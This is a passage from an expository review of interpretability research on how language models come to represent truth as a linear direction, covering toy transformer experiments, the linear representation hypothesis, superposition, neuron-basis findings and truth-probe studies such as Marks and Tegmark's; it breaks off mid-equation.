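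False texts have a negligible effect on the training steps in this derivation. Accordingly, the model with fixed attention learned to separate true from false even at ρ = 1, where its training data contained no false texts. The cancellation is useful because it removes the first statement's influence before the model predicts the second attribute, and the response to false statements is a side effect. This is consistent with the entropy calculation, in which tracking accuracy has no benefit when every text is accurate.

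If the model can also learn where to attend, it can remove the first statement's influence more simply, by ignoring that statement. Ravfogel and colleagues show that, at ρ = 1, training shifts attention towards the second subject. Once nothing from the first statement reaches that position, the model can't compare anything there. This would explain why their fully trained networks, unlike the simplified model, did not separate true from false at ρ = 1. When some texts are false, ignoring the first statement makes the model's predictions worse. This is presumably why the separation still appears at ρ = 0.999, though Ravfogel and colleagues have no proof for that case.

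### Two phases in the fully trained version

The main experiments trained all the model's parameters, including the attention weights and the starting vectors of the tokens. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes, vectors of 256 numbers and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model had memorised the facts and gave the memorised attribute a probability close to 1, even after a false statement. The separation appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, when the model had seen about a million texts, of which roughly 10,000 were false. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after false statements.

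The model has to memorise the facts first, because it cannot detect a mismatch without an expected attribute to compare with. The long delay is also consistent with the small benefit of distinguishing accurate texts from inaccurate ones, which saves only 0.08 bits on average at ρ = 0.99. The delay grew as ρ rose towards 1.

Separation also required large enough vectors. With 64 to 256 numbers per vector and between 512 and 4,096 facts, Ravfogel and colleagues report final AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.96 at the second subject. With 32 numbers per vector, the probes did no better than chance. At the attribute token, where the theorem guarantees a separation in the simplified model, the fully trained networks never exceeded an AUROC of 0.62. The signal affects only the model's prediction at the second subject, so a model that can learn where to attend doesn't need to compute it earlier. In a three-layer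 version, four runs out of five computed it at the attribute token and then copied it to the second subject. A probe that reads only the end of a statement could therefore miss a comparison that the model makes one token later.

When the starting vectors were also trained, part of the memorisation moved into them, so that along their main axis of variation a subject's vector was roughly the negative of its attribute's vector. The pattern in W partly disappeared and varied from run to run. Normalisation was still essential in the one-layer network, where probes did no better than chance before it and separated the classes after it.

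### From symbols to sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple statements about facts such as where people work or which languages they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, and joined the statements in pairs that were either both true or both false. In 99% of the pairs, both statements were true. The networks had two, five or nine layers. Unlike the earlier networks, they also had feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

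Training went through the same phases. The model memorised quickly, then began to separate true from false statements linearly and to make less certain predictions after false ones. By the end, a probe on the final layer was nearly perfect on statements about where people work. In a one-layer version, the probe's accuracy rose, dipped and rose again before it settled. The speed of memorisation hardly varied between runs, but confidence after false statements dropped much sooner in some than in others.

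These results show that the effect doesn't depend on artificial symbols or on the absence of feed-forward layers. But the experimenters built the clustering of errors into the data, so the results don't show how strongly training on ordinary text encourages the separation. A label-free search also needs a direction that works for workplaces, languages and capitals alike, and these networks could not have learned one because each was trained on one type of fact at a time.

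### What carries over to large pretrained models

The separation itself carries over to Llama-3-8B, where a linear probe distinguished true CounterFact sentences from altered ones with over 95% accuracy at every middle and late layer. Ravfogel and colleagues ran their steering experiment at layer 11 because probe accuracy peaked there. Steering tended to make the correct word more probable, but they tested only statements about languages and report no comparison with a random direction of the same size. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports that steering along truth directions reliably flips models' outputs.

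Steering is only weak evidence for the specific circuit, though. In the one-layer model, the final scores don't depend on the coordinate that marks the position, so changing it after normalisation wouldn't change the prediction. Later layers in a deeper network can use the direction, and the steering results suggest that those in Llama-3-8B do.

The small transformer's order of training carries over only partly to Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model from the research group EleutherAI. Ravfogel and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. They gave it CounterFact statements after a context that was entirely true or entirely false, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of context apart.

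| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

In the small model, memorisation was complete before separation began, but in Pythia the two rose together. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a large model keeps meeting new facts throughout its training. Each fact could then go through the two phases at a different time, so the average would look smooth. The measurements can't confirm this, and they are somewhat noisy, since the probe scored 0.38 on the untrained model instead of the expected 0.5 or so.

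Progress in large models may also be less permanent than in the small one. Wen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo3-32B, at different points in training on simple arithmetic problems. The worked examples had the answers 1, 2 and 3, so the model could either solve the next problem or continue the count. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. This test, like their test of surprising claims, measured the model's answers, and its activations may have been more stable. Still, we can't safely assume that a large model goes through a single clean transition, as the small one did at 7,500 batches.

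The nearest evidence for the subtraction step comes from *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which examined GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on texts that state a false attribute. In both models, the attention heads (parallel units that divide up a transformer's attention) that favoured the true answer attended to the stated false attribute and lowered its score. That matches the term −β₂ u(y), by which "Rome" lowers the score of "Rome". But the small transformer described in this section subtracts whichever attribute it reads, true or false, and uses the remainder as a signal. The study did not show that these heads help to produce a truth direction.

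Some evidence also suggests that attention carries the signal. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared what attention and feed-forward layers add to the activations of 14 models, most of them with three billion parameters or fewer. The comparison used pairs of CounterFact sentences that differ in one word, with the activation read at the full stop. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, the attention output separated true from false better than the feed-forward output in all 14 models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the AUROC was 0.90 for attention and 0.82 for feed-forward. In four of the models, though, the difference was below 0.03, the threshold Vicidomini set for counting it as real. Attention may also be merely copying a signal that another component computed at an earlier token, as in the three-layer version of the small model.

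In these models, truth was easiest to read between about a third and two thirds of the way through the network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise found the strongest signal in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. These models may need their earlier layers to work out what a sentence refers to before they can recall the relevant fact, whereas the small model receives each subject as a single token.

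The small model can also only check statements against stored facts, so it cannot check a sum it has never seen. If large models rely on a similar look-up, the weaker results that Poulis and colleagues found for arithmetic are unsurprising. If a single wrong attribute were more common than the correct one, the model would memorise the wrong attribute and treat the correct one as the mismatch.

The role of normalisation has the least support. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the separation, which instead builds up gradually over many layers. If large models used the same circuit, we might also expect true statements to produce shorter vectors than false ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini measured the length of each activation within the plane of the two main directions along which true and false sentences differ. This length barely distinguished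 the two, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56, but the test is indirect because it doesn't measure the length of the whole vector.

None of these studies traces the whole circuit through a pretrained model. Large models may well compare recalled and stated attributes in some other way, because the impossibility proof applies only to a network that adds up separate contributions from each token. Feed-forward layers combine their inputs non-linearly and can detect a mismatch without normalisation. A network with such layers could record the result in many forms, and the comparison does not require it to be a direction.

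## Why networks might store features as directions

Researchers expect a network to record such a result as a direction because of a broader idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns features of every kind. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the name. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction W and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

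h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The features can be complicated functions of the text. Recognising sarcasm, for example, may take a network many non-linear steps. The hypothesis is only that the network then adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how sarcastic the passage is.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, and the weak version covers only some of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a single counterexample refutes the strong version, but none can refute the weak one, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover that feature. They recommend specifying the model, layer, feature and inputs for every claim. General arguments for linearity can therefore make it more plausible that a network represents truth as a direction, but they can't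 replace measuring whether a particular model does.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that researchers mean when they call a feature linear. Take the feature that separates "king" from "queen":

- Measurement: a linear probe on the activation can predict which of the two words comes next.
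- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to the activation makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", without changing unrelated properties such as the language.
- Subspace: the vector from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the vector from "man" to "woman", and so do the vectors for all other such pairs.

A feature can be linear in one of these senses but not another. For example, a probe might find information that later layers don't use, so changing it would not affect the output. Lee and colleagues therefore separate whether a network forms a linear representation from whether it uses one.

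Even when a network does use a feature, the best vector for reading it can be a poor choice for changing it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for cats and happiness. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to the activation when a text is about cats and (1, 1) when it is happy. A probe for cats has to ignore happiness, so it can use the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one. But (1, −1) equals twice the cat vector minus the happy vector, so adding it to an activation would make the network represent the text as doubly about cats and also less happy.

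### What the output layer implies

The strongest mathematical argument for linearity comes from the last step of a language model. The model has a final activation λ for the text so far and an output vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). When one divides the probabilities of two tokens, the normalising factor cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

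The log-odds between any two tokens are a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. If the sum for "queen" over "king" is 1.5, "queen" is about 4.5 times as probable as "king". This linear relationship follows from the design of the output layer, so it holds even in an untrained model.

The output layer gives every pair of words a direction, but it doesn't guarantee that different pairs share one. Gender has a single direction only if the vectors from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman" and so on are parallel, which is the subspace claim. Park and colleagues prove that if they are, their common direction works as a probe for all the pairs, though the scale can vary between pairs. They also prove that, under further conditions, some vector changes the odds for gender without changing the odds for any feature that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation.

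Park and colleagues tested the subspace claim on Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They collected pairs of words for each of 27 features, including gender, verb forms and translation between languages. For each feature, they computed a direction from all the pairs but one and checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. The pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs of words did for every feature except the relation between a thing and its parts.

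The direction computed from French and Spanish words also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, although Park and colleagues had not fitted it to any passages. When they added a vector for gender to the final activation after "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word. At the largest strength they tested, "king" was no longer among the five most probable words.

The angles between directions are harder to interpret. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all the final activations by the transpose of its inverse, leaves every probability unchanged. This keeps parallel vectors parallel but can change the angles between other vectors, so training doesn't determine those angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem consistent with this, that under certain conditions, models that give the same probabilities either all have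 a given linear property or all lack it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two models related by A count as the same, claims about parallel vectors have a definite meaning but claims about ordinary angles don't.

Park and colleagues therefore choose a geometry in which features that can vary independently should be perpendicular, and find that most of their features nearly are. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same perpendicularity almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't appear.

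### Why training might line the pairs up

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer two explanations of why the vectors for different word pairs should become parallel. They simplify language by assuming that every text is based on a list of yes-or-no concepts. The context determines only some of these concepts, and the next token determines them all. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word concerns royalty, but not its gender.

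One explanation relies on contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the odds of female to male are the same in all such contexts, whatever the other concepts are. Then, for the final activation λ of each context,

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ · (γ(woman) − γ(man)).

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the difference between the two word-pair vectors is perpendicular to every such λ. The vectors must therefore be equal, except perhaps in dimensions that these contexts never use. The assumption, which Jiang and colleagues themselves call stringent, holds when concepts are statistically independent, but it is unrealistic for ordinary text, where the odds differ between a sentence about admirals and a sentence about nurses.

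Their other explanation relies on contexts that settle gender, after which the word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. The output layer can approach zero but never reach it. Odds of one in a thousand require a weighted sum of 6.9, and odds of one in a million require 13.8, so training keeps making the word-pair vectors longer. Let w₁ be the final activation for a context that settles on female, w₀ the one for a context that settles on male, and Δ the vector from the male word to the female word of a pair. The relevant part of the training penalty is then

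exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀).

Gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its penalty, changes Δ by adding some multiple of w₁ and subtracting some multiple of w₀, the same two vectors for every word pair. As Δ grows, its random starting value matters less. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with w₁ and w₀ fixed, the vectors for all pairs end up pointing in exactly the same direction. If the activations are trained as well, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between w₁ and w₀ also ends up pointing in that direction.

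They tested the theory on artificial data with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. The word-pair vectors for a given concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1, where 1 means perfectly parallel, even though the data did not satisfy the assumption about equal odds. The result held when they left some contexts out of training, and held reasonably well when the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were concepts. In LLaMA-2, vectors for the same concept were also better aligned than vectors for different concepts, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

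The proofs leave out most of what a language model does. The alignment theorem covers only a simplified part of the training penalty and describes the limit of endless training. Jiang and colleagues also assume that training can freely adjust a vector for each context, as if the rest of the network could produce any final activation. Their concepts are ones that can be identified from the next token. The theory therefore applies fairly directly after "Is the following correct?" and a statement, where the next token may well be "Yes" or "No", but the token after the full stop of an ordinary sentence seldom shows whether the sentence was true.

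### From the last layer to the middle ones

An activation h in a middle layer passes through the layers above it. If F is the function those layers compute, the log-odds between two tokens are a weighted sum of the numbers in F(h). Because F is not linear, the log-odds need not be a weighted sum of the numbers in h.

For example, suppose a middle activation contains two numbers, a and b, each of which is 1 or −1, and the later layers multiply them. The final activation then has a direction that shows whether a and b have the same sign, but no linear probe can read this from the middle activation, for the same reason that none can separate true from false in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer without normalisation. So even when the output layer is linear, a feature need not be a direction in the middle of the network.

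Park and colleagues state that their theory does not address the activations of intermediate layers. However, Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network, and they list why this happens as an open problem.

Elhage and colleagues give a different argument, which does apply to middle layers. Almost every operation in a network begins by taking weighted sums of its input. A feed-forward neuron, for instance, multiplies the activation by a list of weights and adds a constant, as a linear probe does, and then applies a non-linear function. A neuron can therefore pick up a feature in one step if an earlier layer has stored it as a direction, whereas the network needs at least one more layer to decode a feature stored non-linearly. A direction may also help the network generalise, because a later layer that has learned to respond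 to it in one context will respond to it in others.

Each feed-forward neuron in a transformer adds one fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by how active the neuron is, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes. The neurons' total contribution is therefore a sum of fixed vectors multiplied by strengths, which is exactly the form in the linear representation hypothesis. But the hypothesis also needs those strengths to correspond to meaningful features, which the architecture does not ensure.

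This argument is about efficiency, so it doesn't rule out other forms of storage. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network can store a feature non-linearly and recover it over several layers. They think this is generally inefficient, but describe that view as an intuition. The argument is strongest for features that many later components use, since each component would need access to the decoded version if the feature were stored non-linearly.

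### How many directions fit in one space

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular, but a language model presumably needs far more features than that. According to Elhage and colleagues, the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, which lets a model store more features than the space has dimensions. They call this superposition.

This is possible because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. If two random vectors of length 1 have 4,096 coordinates each, the space can be rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of this, 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds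 to an angle of about 89 degrees. In three dimensions, the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.58. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations to test interpretability methods, relies on the same rule, that the overlap between random vectors shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions.

Larger sets of directions can still be nearly perpendicular. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest two would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.11. In general, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

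The disadvantage of superposition is interference. When a feature's strength is read by projecting the activation onto its direction, every other active feature adds a small error. These errors are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel. With 100 other features active at strength 1, the typical total error is √100/64, or about 0.16, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 it is about 0.49, and with 4,096 it is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

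Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones have a cosine of −0.81. The network sets negative readings to zero, so it can easily remove the larger, negative overlap.

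Superposition answers the objection that networks have too few directions for this to be the usual way of storing features, but it doesn't explain why any particular feature should have a direction. A toy network with five features is also much simpler than a language model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks.

### The record from word vectors to board games

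Most of the classic evidence for linear features is from 2013 to 2024. The earliest comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Word vectors were less regular than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in the usual tests but less than 30% in a larger and more varied collection.

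Later work moved from word vectors to the activations of language models. Researchers found directions for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and Pythia models, and for the latitude and longitude of places in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge, so the feature could be used to steer the model as well as to detect the concept.

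Researchers trained a model only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, then tested whether its activations contained the board position. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate, which suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then trained linear probes to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from those of the opponent, and the accuracy rose to 99%.

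The two descriptions of the board contain the same information, given whose turn it is. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. As in the problem of the two signs, colour depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match. The vector from a black piece to a white one therefore reverses with every move, while the vector from "mine" to "yours" stays the same. A probe can fail because the researchers chose the wrong feature, and even a feature with only two values may not have a single direction.

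Whether a linear representation forms may also depend on the training text. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues review, tested whether one fixed linear map could take the activation for a subject to the activation for the matching object, such as from a country to its capital. In the openly available models GPT-J and OLMo-7B, the map tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text. It failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier research had found the same contrast among relations on which the models were accurate, so poor accuracy doesn't explain it. It is still unclear whether frequency is the cause, but the result suggests that models may represent the common examples in a probing study more linearly than the rest.

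Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The evidence for the hypothesis has grown less than the number of papers, because many of them assume linearity to justify their methods and don't compare it with alternatives.

### Circles and magnitudes

The clearest counterexamples to the strong version are features with more than two values. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2025) searched the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They found groups of directions that formed circles, with the days of the week around one and the months around another.

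Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle in a plane, rather than along a single direction. A linear probe can still pick out each day, because a straight line can separate any one point from the other six. But no single vector can be added to every day to give the next one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Moving forward by a day requires a rotation.

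Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday, and changed the activations within the plane of the circle. The answers changed in ways that suggest the models compute with the whole circle. Other researchers have found that models represent the numbers in two-digit additions as a spiral.

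In a July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team argued that the essential property is mathematical linearity, and that features can have more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature can still be one term in the sum that makes up an activation, and researchers could adapt most existing methods to it. The team would consider it a far more serious problem if features did not combine linearly at all.

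Csordás and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case that is a problem for the idea that networks store features as directions. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat a sequence of tokens. Some of the networks stored each token at a magnitude that depended on its position in the sequence.

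The code resembles decimal notation. The number 3.52 stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 on one line, at three different scales. One can find the first digit by checking which interval the number falls in. But no single threshold shows whether the second digit is 5, because it is 5 in 3.52 and 4.52 but not in 3.62 or 4.42, which lie between them. One has to subtract the first digit before reading the second. Similarly, one has to remove the largest layer in the networks to read the next, which is why researchers compare the code to an onion.

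The smallest networks used only this magnitude code, while larger ones also had linear representations. That suggests networks use the code when they have little capacity. A recurrent network that repeats sequences is also a poor guide to a large transformer. Still, the experiment shows that gradient descent doesn't always produce linear representations, even when the task is simple and the network performs it well.

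### The return to neurons in 2026

For years, superposition was also the leading explanation of why individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network has more features than neurons, most neurons have to help represent several features, so researchers must look for each feature in a direction that combines many neurons.

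Several groups have since challenged this account. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own feed-forward neurons describe its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions.

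These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports the essay with measurements. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises one of them, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

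The most relevant results for linear storage come from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), which examined what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the token "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

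Shone and Dunlap also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that these outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This strengthens the case for linear features in the middle layers, where the theory was weakest. If a vector means about the same thing there as it does near the end, the argument from the output layer partly applies to the middle layers too. The link is approximate and empirical, and it covers only the outputs of neurons, which may not include everything that an activation contains. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap added the output vectors of single neurons to activations and could steer models about as well as with trained methods. For detecting harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

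The neuron results weaken one popular piece of evidence for superposition, but they don't remove the need for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons, which gives about 459,000 fixed vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space. At most 4,096 of these vectors can be perpendicular to each other, however clear each neuron's meaning is. Other Anthropic researchers still treat interference as a practical obstacle, for example in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

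A neuron with a clear meaning is itself a direction, so the new work supports the linear hypothesis better than the older picture of tangled neurons did. It provides less evidence about features that depend on many separate pieces of knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. For truth to have its own direction, the components that deal with quite different facts would have to add partly the same vector whenever a statement is correct.

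## How far a single direction separates true statements from false ones

Researchers can test whether different facts contribute the same vector by training a probe on labelled statements about one subject and applying it to statements about another. Any label-free method depends on the result, because it can't find a shared direction if there isn't one.

A probe's accuracy on its own training sentences means little. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 sentences with activations of 4,096 numbers each. With more numbers than sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. Accuracy on new sentences is better evidence, because it shows that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers varies with truth, at least for sentences of that kind.

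The model may not use the sum that a probe computes from its activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his advice. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or trade on them. They adopt three conditions from Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use that pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent truth. Probe accuracy tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

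A probe with two classes also labels every sentence true or false, even when the model has learned nothing about what the sentence says. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods make three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes. Most studies below avoid the problem by using facts the model almost certainly learned.

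### From comparing numbers to translating Spanish

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of simple statements, with a fixed template for each set. One set is about which countries cities are in, another is about what Spanish words mean, and a third compares numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets contain negated versions of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they added three collections of more varied statements from earlier work. They ran the statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

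Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations along their two directions of greatest variation, which can be found without labels. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements from the simple sets formed visibly separate groups. Truth was therefore one of the main ways these activations differed, though Marks and Tegmark had built the sets so that little else would vary.

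The direction separating true statements from false ones sometimes differed between types of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector from false to true for "larger than" statements was roughly the reverse of the vector for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two vectors pointed the same way. The smallest model grouped these statements by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract features, which may include truth.

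Their transfer results support this. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary, and judging them requires different knowledge, so a probe that relied on topic or wording should have failed.

A probe might still succeed by detecting how probable the text is. For the Spanish translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. For the negated translations, the correlation was −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on ordinary text that ended in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely word. These probes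 did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on sets where true statements were less probable than false ones. The probes trained on true and false statements must therefore have been detecting something besides probability.

The experiment can't distinguish truth from what most people believe, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because all their statements are uncontroversial.

### Changing the activations

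To find where a model stores information about a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a run in which the city was Toronto. If the model became more likely to answer "TRUE", that activation mattered to the answer. Replacements had an effect at the city's name and the end of the prompt, as expected, but also at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the activation at the full stop apparently summarises the sentence. The 70-billion-parameter model showed this pattern for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations, so a probe at the full stop may miss part of what that model computes.

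They then tried to change the model's verdict with the probe directions themselves. The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes. This can tilt the direction away from the vector that the model adds for truth, for the same reason that the best probe for cats in the earlier example differed from the cat vector. A simpler method avoids the problem. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

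θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Any feature that varies independently of truth has the same average in both groups, so it cancels out.

Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false Spanish translations and subtracted it from those of true ones. In the results below, 0 means the model's verdict did not change, and 1 means it labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

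| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
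| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found by difference of means affected the output much more than the one found by logistic regression, although the two methods classified these translations about equally well. Two probes can therefore classify statements about equally well even when only one uses a direction that strongly affects the output.

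The last row weakens the case that the effect is specific to truth. The direction derived from likely and unlikely text also changed the verdicts considerably, even though it was a poor classifier of truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish translations. Repeating the interventions on negated translations, where the correlation is reversed, would show whether truth or probability explains the effect. The prompt asks the model to label the statement, so the results don't show that the model uses the same direction when it simply continues a text.

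### The word "not"

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann had found a serious failure when they reconstructed a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained probes on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on a topic left out of training. The probes were small neural networks with several layers, so they could also detect non-linear patterns. On activations from LLaMA-30B, the reconstructed probes classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy.

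Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

Their explanation is that the probes had learned a property that matches truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. They list several candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". More varied training data can rule out some of these but not all, because experimenters must label the training sentences correctly, and the sentences people can label with confidence tend to be widely believed and easy to verify.

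An accuracy below 50% on negated sentences is more informative than one at 50%, because it shows that the probe's readings still vary with truth, but in reverse.

### A plane with two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a simple model that explains the reversal. They used affirmative and negated statements on six topics and read the activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

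a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

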